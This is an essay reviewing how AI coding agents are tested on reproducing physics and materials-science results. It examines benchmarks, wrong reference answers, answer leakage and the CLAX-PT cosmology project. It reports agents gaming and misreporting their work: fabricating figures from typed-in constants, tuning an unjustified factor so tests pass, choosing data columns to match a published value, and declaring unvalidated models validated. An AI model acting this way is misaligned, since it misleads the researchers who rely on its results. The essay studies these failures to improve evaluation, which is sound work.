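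In a Skyrme–Hartree–Fock calculation, each proton and neutron in a nucleus moves in an average field, or potential, created by all the others. The field determines where the particles are likely to be, and their positions determine the field. The program starts with a guess, calculates the particles' states, works out the new field from them, and repeats until the field stops changing, which makes it self-consistent. The agent instead chose a fixed field and solved a simpler equation for one particle at a time.

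The nuclear radii and total binding energies were reasonably accurate, so comparing those alone would have been reassuring. The energies of individual particles were wrong by 6–14 MeV, at least twelve times the permitted error of 0.5 MeV. A finer grid would not have helped, because the simpler equation converges well, as the one for small swings does. A self-consistency check exposes the substitution by calculating the field that the computed distribution of particles would create and comparing it with the field the program used.

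**Figures from preset formulas.** The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) method finds the lowest-energy state of a chain of interacting quantum particles. It builds up the chain while keeping only the most important states, then sweeps back and forth along it to improve the result. The agent's sweeping stage only repeated the build-up. Its plotting scripts drew smooth decay curves from constants typed into the code instead of using the simulation's results. The data in several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

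A real DMRG result changes at least slightly with the number of states the program keeps, so the exactly identical curves here reveal a problem, even though they would seem to pass a convergence test. Changing an input to see whether the output responds is a quick test for any program. It would also have exposed a mistake by GPT-6 Astra in the antenna task in *PAPERBENCHX*, where the agent defined a critical length but never used it in the model. An evaluator can also check a DMRG program by solving a very short chain exactly and comparing the results. Some agents on the DMRG task did switch to exact solutions, but they used them to replace DMRG on longer chains, where exact solutions quickly require too much computation.

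The DMRG figures are fabrications as well as errors. *PRBench* found the same sequence of events in several tasks, though it gives no count. The agent wrote plausible code, ran into crashes, slow convergence or other difficulties, and did not find the cause. It then filled the output files with rough approximations, fitted curves or typed-in values, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden. The paper attributes this to agents gradually losing sight of early instructions during a long run. That is plausible, but the benchmark did not test it, for example by repeating the instruction late in the run. Newer agents seem to fabricate results less often. In *Into the Unknown*, only two of 135 submissions contained typed-in results, although the tasks were different.

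Some of *PRBench*'s other failures would have been even easier to find. In a task on the strong force, an agent confused *k*, the paper's symbol for the tension of the string-like field between quarks, with κ, a parameter of the modern version of the method. Because tension has units and κ is a pure number, a unit check should have caught the error if the agent had kept track of units. In a task on atoms in strong laser fields, an agent reversed a condition and so excluded the main ways in which electrons escape. Plotting the escape rate against the laser's strength might have exposed this error.

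According to the paper, the agents almost never worked backwards from a strange result to its cause, and their traces contained few tests of simple cases. By November, agents tested their work more often, but not always well. You et al. studied the 143 runs of GPT-6 Astra on *FrontierPhysics* that had failed the first marking. They saw a lack of rigour in 48% of them, often in checks that relied on the assumption being tested or ignored special cases. In a task on how polymers scatter radiation, the agent kept an incorrect sign rule and adjusted other parameters to compensate. It then declared the model validated, although its own appendix described the unresolved problem.

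### AutoMat

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) introduced AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from ten papers. Most are specific enough to check with a calculation, such as a claim about the energy needed to put an atom in the wrong place in a crystal. For some claims, the agent has to reconstruct the procedure from the paper. For others, it gets essential code or data, or finished results to interpret. The usual time limit was 72 hours, on up to 96 processor cores.

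An evaluating agent with access to an expert's step-by-step solution scored each attempt from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest success rate, at 53%, and GPT-5.4 in Codex had the lowest, at 23%. Both models are now out of date. Success rates ranged from 37% to 71% when the agents had the essential code or data. When they had to work from the paper, every agent except the one with Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero.

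Experts independently scored 40 of the attempts, and the evaluator's scores were within one point of theirs in 80% of cases. The evaluator was slightly stricter on average, so the true success rates may be a little higher. The benchmark contains only claims that the papers' authors could help to reproduce, so it cannot test whether an agent would recognize a false claim.

AutoMat and *PRBench* both find that understanding a paper is easier than reproducing it. In a separate test, Opus 4.6 could read the papers and files but not run anything. It scored 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claims and 3.83 for identifying the right parameters. For 28 of the 85 claims, it understood what was claimed but missed details needed to reproduce it.

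The two benchmarks classify failures differently. The table shows how often each AutoMat failure type occurred in the five combinations of model and harness, along with the closest *PRBench* type. An attempt can have several types of failure.

| AutoMat failure type | Share of attempts | Closest *PRBench* failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete procedure | 41–66% | DMRG without real sweeps |
| Departure from the method | 19–32% | Fixed potential instead of a self-consistent one |
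| Lack of resources or failed execution | 14–40% | Programs that run out of memory or time |
| Overconfident assessment | 7–21% | Accepting empty or implausible output |
| Circular reasoning | 5–22% | Typed-in or fitted results |
| Excessive simplification | 2–12% | A textbook equation instead of the full one |

The percentages are rough. When experts also labelled 73 of the attempts, they shared at least one label with the evaluator, or agreed that there was no failure, in 68% of cases.

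*AutoMat* has no separate category for small mistakes in formulas, the most common problem in *PRBench*. One likely reason is that materials scientists rely on large, well-tested programs, so the agents seldom had to write the equations themselves. They had to choose the right settings and input files and finish a long series of steps. A wrong setting can be as hard to notice as a wrong sign in an equation, but an unfinished procedure is usually easy to see.

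Two of AutoMat's case studies are failures of this visible kind, in which the agent didn't produce a wrong number that could mislead a reader. Both concern caesium lead bromide, a crystal with possible uses in solar cells. In one, the agent noticed that the supplied files described a crystal with a missing atom, while the claim concerned an extra one. It gave up after less than nine minutes without building the structure it needed. In the other, the agent needed a data file for each of three elements. It assumed that all three files had the same version number, failed to find two of them and concluded that the calculation was impossible.

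A third case involved a silent error. The claim was that a neural network predicts the phases of certain alloys with an accuracy of about 0.89 in a particular temperature range. The data file had no column labelled as temperature, so the agent searched 35 columns for one that looked suitable and chose the wrong one. It then tried several ranges and kept the combination whose accuracy, 0.8894, was closest to the published value. Setting the column and range before calculating any accuracy would have prevented the agent from choosing them to match that value. The evaluator noticed the problem but still gave the attempt 4 out of 5, so AutoMat's success rates can include results that agree with the paper only because the agent selected them to.

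## What agreement with a known answer shows

The most common check on an agent's number is to compare it with one that people already trust. If the agent reports that a ball takes 4.52 seconds to fall 100 metres, and the reference value is also 4.52, it is natural to conclude that the agent did the calculation correctly. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The reference value is right.
2. The agent could not have known it.
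3. The tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match, is small enough to exclude wrong methods.
4. Nobody, including the agent, used the match to adjust the calculation.

How much a match proves depends on how often a faulty calculation would also match. Suppose that half of an agent's calculations are correct, and that 95% of the correct ones match the reference. If only 10% of the faulty ones match, the probability that a matching calculation is correct is

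0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 90%.

If 60% of the agent's faulty calculations match because it has seen the answer, the probability that a matching calculation is correct falls to 61%, not much higher than the 50% before the comparison. A loose tolerance or some tuning has the same effect. A wrong reference answer instead makes correct calculations look faulty.

### Wrong references and faulty graders

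Reference answers are often wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), by a team mostly from Yale University, examined six physics benchmarks. The benchmark questions are exercises rather than research projects, but they are also graded by comparison with a reference answer. From four of the benchmarks, the team collected 250 questions on which the graders had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, and asked physics PhD students to find out why.

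| Cause of the rejection | Questions (of 250) |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 |
| Correct answer that the grader failed to recognize | 95 |
| Error by the model | 12 |

In one question, the quantity to find was (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars in the sky. The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct. In another case, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6*P*/18, an equal value in a different form.

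Two reviewers looked at each of 196 questions and chose the same cause for 71% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault, neither of which counts against the model. Only 22 were about whether the model was at fault. Even if it was at fault in all 22, its errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 rejections, provided the reviewers were right about the rest. All the reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have biased them.

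A bigger limitation is that the students reviewed only rejected answers, and an audit of this kind can raise a model's score but is unlikely to lower it. Nobody checked whether any of the 252 answers the graders had accepted matched a wrong reference or came from a faulty derivation.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did check accepted answers in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They asked three models to solve, in numbered steps, 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions also used in the Yale study. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right final answer, but 24 of those, about one in six, contained a genuine error along the way. The count of 24 is uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of those cases. While choosing the questions, the team found that 16 of 99 reference answers were wrong or physically impossible.

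Faulty tests can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. One example is CritPt, a benchmark of unpublished research-level challenges, where GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 32.3% on 70 challenges. After Ansari and colleagues had experts review 56 of them, repair 19 and exclude two, the model scored 87.5% on the remaining 54. Most of the difference did not come from the repairs, because the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges in their original wording.

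It is hard to say which score is closer to the truth. CritPt's official answers are secret, so the experts had to derive their own. Only one expert worked on each challenge, and they were allowed to use AI tools. If an expert relied on a model similar to the one under test, both could have made the same mistake. Ansari and colleagues also cite a separate audit by Anthropic, in which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% after experts had corrected 31 of the problem statements. That supports the higher score, but only people with access to the official answers can explain the gap.

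Published research values can be wrong too. The manganese telluride value against which Huang's agent compared its result, for example, had not converged.

### How an agent can know the answer

An answer can reach an agent in three ways. The text used to train the model may contain it, which is called training-data leakage. The agent may find it on the web during the run. Or people may supply it in the prompt or the files.

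Training-data leakage is the hardest kind of leakage to detect because the trace doesn't record what the model has memorized. The agent may write out a full derivation and end with a memorized number that does not follow from it. One way to test for this is to change the problem so that the memorized number is no longer correct.

A web search does leave a record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied such records on six medical benchmarks. They distinguish three levels of leakage:

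- the search returns links to the benchmark itself;
- the agent opens a page that contains the question or its source, but not the answer;
- the agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer.

In one older benchmark, the agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. When it found a leaked answer, it got over 95% of the questions right on three of the benchmarks and 73% on a harder one, which had only 22 such cases. Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage still raised overall scores by 4% at most, partly because the agent could already answer many of these questions. That estimate doesn't show whether a particular physics result depended on a leaked answer, so someone has to look at the trace. A simple check is to search the trace for the reference value and see whether it appears before the calculation has produced it.

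In a reproduction, people usually give the agent the answer, either in the paper that describes the method, as in *PRBench*, or in the prompt, as in the DELPHI neutrino analysis. An instruction not to look at the answer, like the one Gao and colleagues gave, works only if the agent obeys it. Removing the values from the files is safer, but it does not remove them from the web or the model's memory.

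### *TheoPhysEval* and the question of memory

*TheoPhysEval*, the set of 50 theory problems from October 2026, used unpublished problems to avoid leakage. Some came from physicists' private notes. More often, a contributor took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it enough that the old answer would not reveal the new one. One such problem is to find the Page time of a black hole, roughly when the entropy of its radiation stops growing. Adapting the original paper's calculation from five dimensions to four took one of that paper's authors about a day.

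The team asked for numbers instead of formulas to make marking easier. Each agent attempted every problem twice, once with web search and once without, and could run code both times. The last column of the table shows how many problems each agent solved in only one attempt.

| Agent | Solved with search | Solved without search | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 4 |
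| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 26 | 17 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% at a cost of about $2.33 per problem. The one problem it missed was to find a differential equation that fits a curve, and the intended solution stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation". No other agent solved it either.

Here too, some of the reference solutions were wrong at first. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that Astra initially seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. The organizers showed it the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and it replied that the experts had made the mistakes. The experts checked, corrected their solutions and found that Astra had been right. This is good evidence for Astra's answers to those problems. But the check began with Astra's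 apparent failures, so it would have missed any error that Astra and an expert had both made. Shared errors are a real possibility because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

Removing search had only a small effect, and *TheoPhysEval* concludes from this that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. The best evidence is a problem about a particular solution of the equations of gravity. The prompt cites a 2016 paper and uses its notation but omits its formulas. According to *TheoPhysEval*, a person could not start without looking them up. Astra and Opus both solved the problem without search.

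A simpler explanation for many other problems is that the agents did not need the papers. A problem about microbial growth includes the full equation, and one about a game with three holes needs no literature. Some prompts also included key references. Removing search should make little difference on such problems, whether or not the model has memorized the papers. An agent may also derive a formula from general principles. One problem uses a construction from a May 2026 paper, and Astra and Opus both solved it without search. If their training ended before then, they cannot have memorized the paper, although earlier papers may describe something similar.

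Individual results also varied more than the totals suggest. GLM-5.3's total changed by only five problems, but its outcome changed on 17. Four of those were linked problems in which one early sign error made the rest wrong. Each agent had only one attempt under each condition, so nobody can separate the effect of search from chance. A better test would use only problems that depend on a missing formula, repeat each attempt several times, and compare papers from before and after the model's training ended.

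Whichever explanation is right, remembering a method is different from remembering an answer. Physicists also know formulas by heart, and an agent that recalls one still has to apply it correctly to a new case. Search can make this harder. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the published formulas for five dimensions without adapting them to four. On a problem about particles in a swirling fluid, Opus used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the prompt, but solved the problem correctly without search.

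### How close is close enough?

A match is less convincing when the tolerance is loose. In the pendulum example, the textbook equation always gives the small-swing period, while a better approximation multiplies that period by 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the release angle in radians.

| Release angle | Correct period | Small-swing equation | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.040 | 1.000 (3.8% too low) | 1.039 (0.1% too low) |
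| 90° | 1.180 | 1.000 (15% too low) | 1.154 (2.2% too low) |
| 135° | 1.528 | 1.000 (35% too low) | 1.347 (12% too low) |

At 45°, both approximations fall within 5% of the reference, so a match doesn't show whether the agent solved the full equation or one of the approximations. Here, changing the angle distinguishes the equations better than tightening the tolerance. At 90°, the same 5% tolerance rules out the small-swing equation but not the corrected one, and at 135° it rules out both.

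A sensible tolerance is larger than the differences between competent calculations and smaller than the error of any plausible wrong method, so it depends on the quantity. For silicon's lattice constant, the spacing of the crystal's repeating pattern, two standard approximations give about 5.40 and 5.47 ångströms. The measured value is 5.43, so a 5% tolerance would accept both results and many other values. The band gap, the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current, varies much more with the choice of approximation. In one material that Huang's agent studied, switching to a more demanding approximation raised the gap by 69%, so a 5% tolerance is a fairly strict test for that quantity.

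### When the match becomes the target

An agent that can see the reference answer may keep changing its calculation until the numbers agree, as one did in AutoMat's alloy case. That agreement is not evidence that the result is correct, even if the agent actually ran every calculation.

Tuning can be unintentional. A physicist who gets an unexpected result looks for mistakes, and usually stops looking once the result matches expectations. An agent with the known answer in its context can do the same. The trace then shows many revisions before the result matches that answer and none afterward.

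Agreement is also weaker evidence when the agent could adjust more quantities to produce it. A program with one free factor can reproduce any single reference value exactly, so testing it requires at least a second value. For instance, if the agent scaled a predicted histogram to match the known total, only the shape still counts as evidence. The best protection is to fix the method before comparing its results with the known answer, as particle physicists do when they blind an analysis.

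### Reproducing 111 papers

*Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026) is the largest study of agents reproducing physics papers. Huang gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of 111 published papers that use Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. A fresh agent read each paper, wrote a plan, ran the calculations and compared its results with the published ones, usually within two to four hours.

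The agent came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 numerical claims, and within 10% for 83.2%. For lattice constants, 62 of 63 values were within 5%, but the silicon example suggests that this is not a demanding standard. The median difference of 0.25% is more convincing. The 75.8% is a success rate only for claims that the agent itself judged feasible and chose to attempt, with the published values available to it throughout.

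The agent raised substantive concerns about the methods or results of 47 papers (42%), although nobody had asked it for criticism. In one paper, the calculated splitting between two energy levels in tungsten disulfide was 571 meV. The agent got 429 meV, and experiments give 400–410 meV. For a related material, the agent's result agreed with the same paper to within 2%. Under a strict comparison with the paper, the agent's tungsten disulfide value would have counted as a failure even though it is closer to experiment.

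Huang reports that 85 of the agent's 88 concerns appeared only after it had run a calculation. Of the other three, one came from a corrupted file and another was about an adsorption energy, the energy with which a molecule sticks to a surface, that was thousands of times too large to be plausible. The third was about a paper that left out the atomic positions needed to repeat its calculation. Huang concludes that criticism comes from reproducing a paper rather than reading it.

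The figure of 85 depends on how one sorts the concerns. Huang used a program that searched for keywords in the agent's final report, then checked a sample by hand. When an AI judge sorted the concerns again without knowing the first result, it classed only 63 of the 88 (72%) as arising after a calculation. In the other cases, the agent had already noted the problem while reading, and the calculation only showed how large it was. The instructions also asked for a reproduction, so the agent had little reason to write down objections as it read.

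The study also does not establish that the 88 concerns were right. Huang checked when concerns arose, not whether they were valid, and the paper reports no systematic review by the original authors or independent experts. A few concerns have good support, such as the one about tungsten disulfide. In another case, two different treatments of the inner electrons both gave vibration frequencies roughly half the published ones. But only 21 of the 88 concerns are classed as errors in the paper. The rest are possible biases, missing corrections, limitations and similar issues. When a second computer repeated the work on 12 papers, the two agents raised overlapping substantive concerns on only five. The 42% is best understood as the share of papers that deserve a second look, not the share that contain errors.

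### Reading and rerunning

In a second part of the study, Huang asked the agent to criticize a 2016 paper about very small transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony. The agent received the paper and the working files from an earlier reproduction, and had to list its concerns before using any tools. It listed 14, including that the paper assumes zero electrical resistance where the metal contacts meet the material, an assumption stated in a single sentence. So an agent can find serious problems without running anything new, if someone asks it to.

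The agent had expected a more accurate band gap to change the transistor's behaviour considerably, but in the calculations the "on" current fell by only 4%. Contact resistance mattered much more. The agent estimated that even the best contacts ever measured would be too resistive for the smallest of the transistors to perform as the paper claims. In their published reports, the human referees raised neither this problem nor the agent's other main objection, about sensitivity to added impurities.

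The agent ran calculations but still misinterpreted them. It fitted a straight line to three vibration frequencies and presented the resulting negative value as a physical finding, when the value came from the choice of a straight line. A workshop reviewer spotted the mistake by reading the manuscript, and also found faulty citations.

Other evidence on how well models find errors by reading papers is mixed. Huang cites a 2025 test in which models that only read papers found about 21% of the known serious errors. Newer models may do better. Andreas Karch, a physicist who contributed to *TheoPhysEval*, told Kagan-Kans that he gives Astra one of his old papers every day and that it has comments on nearly all of them. The article does not report how many of these comments are correct or whether Astra runs calculations to reach them.

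Knowing that a number matches can also make a reviewer less attentive. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the 237 solutions. When the final answer was wrong, giving the models the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions they caught by 30 percentage points. When the final answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, giving them the answer showed no sign of helping. In a further experiment, the researchers told the models that a wrong answer was correct. The share of flawed solutions they flagged fell by 66 points, to well below the level without any reference answer. When a false reference answer contradicted a sound solution, the models often reported a nonexistent error partway through it.

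Human reviewers may be less suggestible, but it also makes sense for them to judge the method before looking at the comparison. Someone who only reads an agent's paper can judge its assumptions, interpretation and use of the literature, but cannot tell whether the code does what the text describes, and a good match in the results table may discourage them from asking. At least one reviewer should therefore rerun a central result, preferably with an input changed so that the published number is no longer the right answer.

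### Better tests

**Unpublished targets** are the most direct way to prevent leakage. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The same could be done in physics, although authors might favour an agent that took the same approach they did. Such targets are hard to obtain because contributors have to delay or give up a publication. They also stop preventing leakage once their solutions are public. The solution to one *TheoPhysEval* problem appeared in the literature soon after the tests, and the organizers have since put the whole collection online. Suvrat Raju, who started the project, told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version.

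**Sealed answers** remain useful as a test for longer. TPBench, a collection of 57 problems in particle theory and cosmology that Menzo and colleagues list in their survey, keeps some of its problems private for this reason. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in answers they cannot see, as the dispute over CritPt shows. One compromise is to have a second group of experts solve the problems independently before the test and to release the answers afterward. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the answer file beforehand would prove that nobody changed it in the meantime.

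**Varying the parameters** takes less work, since anyone with a trusted program can produce new reference values by changing the inputs. It also exposes errors that happen to cancel. The program that Huang used for the transistor calculations had several faults, including a factor-of-two error in the treatment of electron spin, that offset one another for the device shapes in the published paper. Only calculations with other shapes separated them. The new cases should be ones where plausible wrong methods give clearly different answers, as with the pendulum released from 135°.

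**Several independent references** protect against errors in any one of them. For tungsten disulfide, the measurements showed that the published calculation was the more likely source of the disagreement. But references don't protect against errors they share. Two papers that use the same approximation for the inner electrons will both have its errors, and two experts who consult the same model may both repeat its mistakes.

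## The difference between passing a test and reasoning about physics

Matching a reliable, hidden reference value doesn't show how an agent reached its number. This matters most when the agent moves on to a problem without a reference value, where nobody can use a match to judge whether its method is sound or it just got lucky.

### What counts as physical reasoning

Physical reasoning here means the ability to do five things. The pendulum released from the horizontal gives an example of each:

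- Choose a model and justify it. The small-swing equation will not do, because the swing is wide.
- Predict before computing. A wide swing should take longer than a small one, because the restoring force grows more slowly than the angle.
- Say where an approximation fails. The small-swing period is within 1% of the correct one only up to a release angle of about 23°.
- Trace an anomaly to its cause. If the energy rises by 23% on the way down, one of the terms in the equations is wrong, and the task is to find it.
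- Reject a result that fits for no reason. Multiplying the small-swing period by 1.18 gives the right answer at 90°, but the 1.18 comes from the answer itself and is wrong at every other angle.

Other people can observe all of these abilities, but no physics test can settle whether an agent is conscious or has some inner understanding of pendulums. An agent can have some of these abilities and lack others. In their collider study, Gao and colleagues found the agent useful for moving quickly from an inconsistency to a possible explanation and a targeted check, which is a large part of tracing an anomaly, but people had chosen the question and the model.

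### The CLAX-PT project

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes an agent that passed its tests with the wrong physics. Nguyen, a cosmologist, supervised Claude Code for 12 working days in spring 2026 while it built CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. An established program, CLASS-PT, already makes these predictions, and Nguyen used it as the reference for every test. CLAX-PT can also calculate how much the predictions change when the inputs change slightly.

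The work took 57 sessions. The agent started each one with no memory of the earlier ones, so it kept a log of what it had tried. Nguyen wrote rules that banned fudge factors, which are numbers that have no basis in the theory and are tuned to make a test pass. The rules also required tests with several sets of cosmological parameters.

Nguyen recorded 15 issues. The agent resolved ten alone, and most of these were wrong conventions, such as a matrix stored by rows instead of columns, or badly copied formulas. Nguyen helped it resolve two more faster by noticing that some numbers were the wrong size. The remaining three needed the physicist, who proposed a new design for the code, rejected a fudge factor and identified the formula that should replace it.

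The appendix gives a slightly different count. It marks 11 events as autonomous, but one is a change to a test and another is the agent's introduction of the fudge factor. That leaves nine faults the agent repaired alone.

### Why 33 sessions of tuning failed

CLAX-PT calculates power spectra, which describe how strongly matter or galaxies cluster at each length scale. Sound waves in the early universe left small wiggles in these spectra. Large-scale motions of matter have since blurred the wiggles, so a prediction has to damp them by the right amount.

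The right amount depends on direction. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light, but the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes the redshift. This distorts the map along the line of sight and blurs the wiggles more in that direction. The damping multiplies the wiggles by a factor that contains e^(−*k*²Σ²), where *k* is larger for smaller scales and

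Σ²(μ) = (1 + *f*(2 + *f*)μ²)*A* + *f*²μ²(μ² − 1)*B*.

Here μ is 0 across the line of sight and 1 along it, *f* measures how fast cosmic structure is growing, and *A* and *B* measure the large-scale motions. Σ² is *A* across the line of sight and (1 + *f*)²*A* along it, where the second term vanishes. With *f* = 0.7, which is about right for the redshift in the tests, Σ² is 2.9 times as large along the line of sight as across it. If the exponential leaves 61% of the wiggles across the line of sight, it leaves 24% along it.

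Cosmologists summarize the dependence on direction with a few weighted averages over all directions, called multipoles. The agent's code used precomputed averages, stored as matrices, and applied the damping afterwards. This is exact only if the damping is the same in every direction, because a factor that varies with direction can't be moved outside an average.

A toy example with two directions shows why a single damping factor can't reproduce both the average strength of the wiggles and the difference between directions. If the undamped wiggles have strength 1 across the line of sight and 3 along it, which is close to the real ratio, their average is 2 and their difference is 2. After damping, the strengths are 0.61 and 0.72, with an average of 0.67 and a difference of 0.11. A common damping factor would have to be 0.33 to get the average right and 0.055 to get the difference right.

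The agent could adjust many coefficients, but they belonged to polynomials in μ, which cannot reproduce the exponential exactly, so every solution it tried was wrong. For 33 sessions, each repair improved one multipole and made another worse, with errors between 8% and 86%. According to Nguyen, the agent worked methodically and used the log to avoid repeating itself.

Nguyen then told the agent that "the current architecture may be the wrong frame" and asked whether its matrices could represent the physics at all. The agent defended its design and kept tuning. It changed course in response to a physical concept, damping that depends on direction. In its first sessions, the agent had found two branches in the CLASS-PT code, one where damping was equal in all directions and one where it was not, and had chosen the simpler one. It now recognized that it needed the other. Nguyen proposed calculating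 the full spectrum in a set of directions, each with its own damping, and then averaging. The agent rebuilt the code to do this in a single session, and the errors fell to about 1–2%.

The general prompt probably failed because the agent could not judge whether the matrices could represent the physics without already knowing which feature of the physics mattered. The concept named that feature, but it may also have helped by directing the agent to code it had already read. Nguyen did not test a prompt that pointed to the other branch without mentioning physics, and acknowledges that this leaves the explanation open.

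### The factor 0.27

After the redesign, two of the nine spectra were still wrong by 1–2%. The agent traced the error to the leading term of the calculation,

*P*(*k*) = *P*(smooth) + e^(−Σ²*k*²) (1 + Σ²*k*²) *P*(wiggles),

which still used the same damping in every direction. It then put an adjustable number α into the bracket, making it 1 + αΣ²*k*² on the most natural reading of Nguyen's description. It tried values between 0 and 1 and found that α = 0.27 brought the largest error below 1% in all nine spectra. The tests passed, and the agent saved the change as a fix.

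A simplified calculation shows how such a number can work. It covers only the line of sight and assumes that Σ²*k*² is 0.5 in the formula without direction and that *f* is 0.5. With these values, which are chosen to give the agent's α, the exponent should be 1.5² × 0.5 = 1.125.

| Wiggle factor | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct damping | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Same damping in every direction | 0.91 | 0.91 |
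| Same damping, with α = 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The patched formula is right at *f* = 0.5 because α was tuned there. At *f* = 0.7 it is 19% too high because it doesn't contain *f*. Another cosmology changes *f* and the amount of blurring, so it needs a different α.

The tests passed because the agent had chosen α to fit the same reference data that the tests used. The tolerance also helped, because the wiggles make up only a few per cent of the power, so the damping could be wrong by much more than 1% while the total stayed within the 1% limit.

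It is less clear why the tests at other cosmologies, which had been in place from the start, did not catch the problem. Nguyen does not report the size of the error for α = 0.27 at any other cosmology. The formula shows that the patch would be wrong there, but not by how much. Setting α to zero exposed the patch, because errors then rose above 1% in spectra that should not have needed a correction. Nguyen also asked what α stood for in the theory and whether it came from CLASS-PT. The agent correctly answered that it had no derivation and appeared nowhere in the reference code.

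The three-line code replacement moved the leading term inside the existing loop over directions and used each direction's damping, with no tuned number. All nine spectra then passed, 50 minutes after the agent had introduced α.

The agent had the rule against fudge factors throughout, but still treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. The mistake is understandable because the same calculation has legitimate free parameters, such as those for how closely galaxies trace matter. Unlike α, each of those represents a physical effect. Someone with no knowledge of cosmology could have asked where α came from, and a harness could prompt the agent to explain the origin of every new parameter, but finding the right formula required more knowledge of physics.

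Even a match without tuned numbers shows only that CLAX-PT agrees with CLASS-PT. In *The Redshift-Space Galaxy Power Spectrum at Two-Loop Order* (2026), a separate calculation agreed better with CLASS-PT once it adopted the same damping approximations, so CLASS-PT is not exact.

### One project and one observer

Nguyen supervised the agent, classified the interventions and wrote the paper. The development log records the fixes but not who proposed them, and the session transcripts no longer exist, so the classification relies partly on memory. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the study had little chance of recording advice that was wrong or that slowed the agent down.

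Nguyen concludes that the code's trustworthiness depended more on the supervision than on the model's ability. One project cannot establish that, because it did not compare different models or different kinds of supervision. The paper names the models only as Sonnet and Opus, and newer versions have since replaced those available at the time. The case shows how an agent can pass a good set of tests with bad physics, but not how often this happens.

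### "It matches, so it reasoned"

People rarely spell out the argument from a match to reasoning, but it needs two premises:

1. The agent's result matches a trusted reference.
2. Only physical reasoning could have produced the match.

An agent reasoned about physics if its result matches the reference and it derived that result from the physics. The evidence for the second condition is usually weaker. For example, CLAX-PT matched its reference with α = 0.27, but the agent found that number by trying values.

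An agent can also match the expected answer by recalling it from memory. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 biology questions that agents were supposed to answer from data on individual cells. They ran each agent on the original data, on data without the relevant evidence, and on data in which the evidence pointed to another answer. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies a certain type of cell. It noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but answered PECAM1 anyway, and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

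The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without any data. The score was 41% when Zhang and Li counted a correct answer only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the evidence when it was reversed. This standard is slightly harsh, since a biologist who saw one dataset contradict a well-known fact might reasonably suspect the dataset, though a careful biologist would mention the conflict. When the researchers hid the gene names in ten of the tasks, agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs instead of 58%. The agents could evidently use the data but often relied on what they already knew.

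A match is fairly good evidence of reasoning if someone has ruled out tuning and memory, and if the instructions did not already contain the solution.

### "It needed help, so it did not reason"

The opposite argument starts from the interventions:

1. The agent received help with a step.
2. It would have failed without the help.
3. An agent that fails at one step without help is not reasoning about the problem at all.

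The second premise is usually untested, although 33 failed sessions support it well for the CLAX-PT redesign. The third is false, because both agents had some of the abilities that make up physical reasoning and lacked others. The CLAX-PT agent could not find the idea of directional damping, but it could work out what the idea meant for the code. Schwartz's Claude could also derive a new function after being told that its formula was wrong.

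Students also tune parameters and need hints, and nobody concludes that they cannot reason. Nguyen compares the interventions to advising a graduate student, but thinks a student would have grown uneasy about 0.27 and eventually asked what it meant. That is plausible for a good student, but *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which is critical of agents, concedes that people without training also fail to ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong. The comparison is also limited because a student who learns why 0.27 was a mistake should recognize the next fudge factor, while an agent that starts without memory needs someone to put the lesson in its notes.

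An agent's explanation may not be what produced its answer, so even a convincing derivation doesn't prove that the agent reasoned about the physics. Zhang and Li show that no single run can settle the question, because two agents could write exactly the same trace and still respond differently if the evidence changed. An agent that gives no explanation may still have reasoned.

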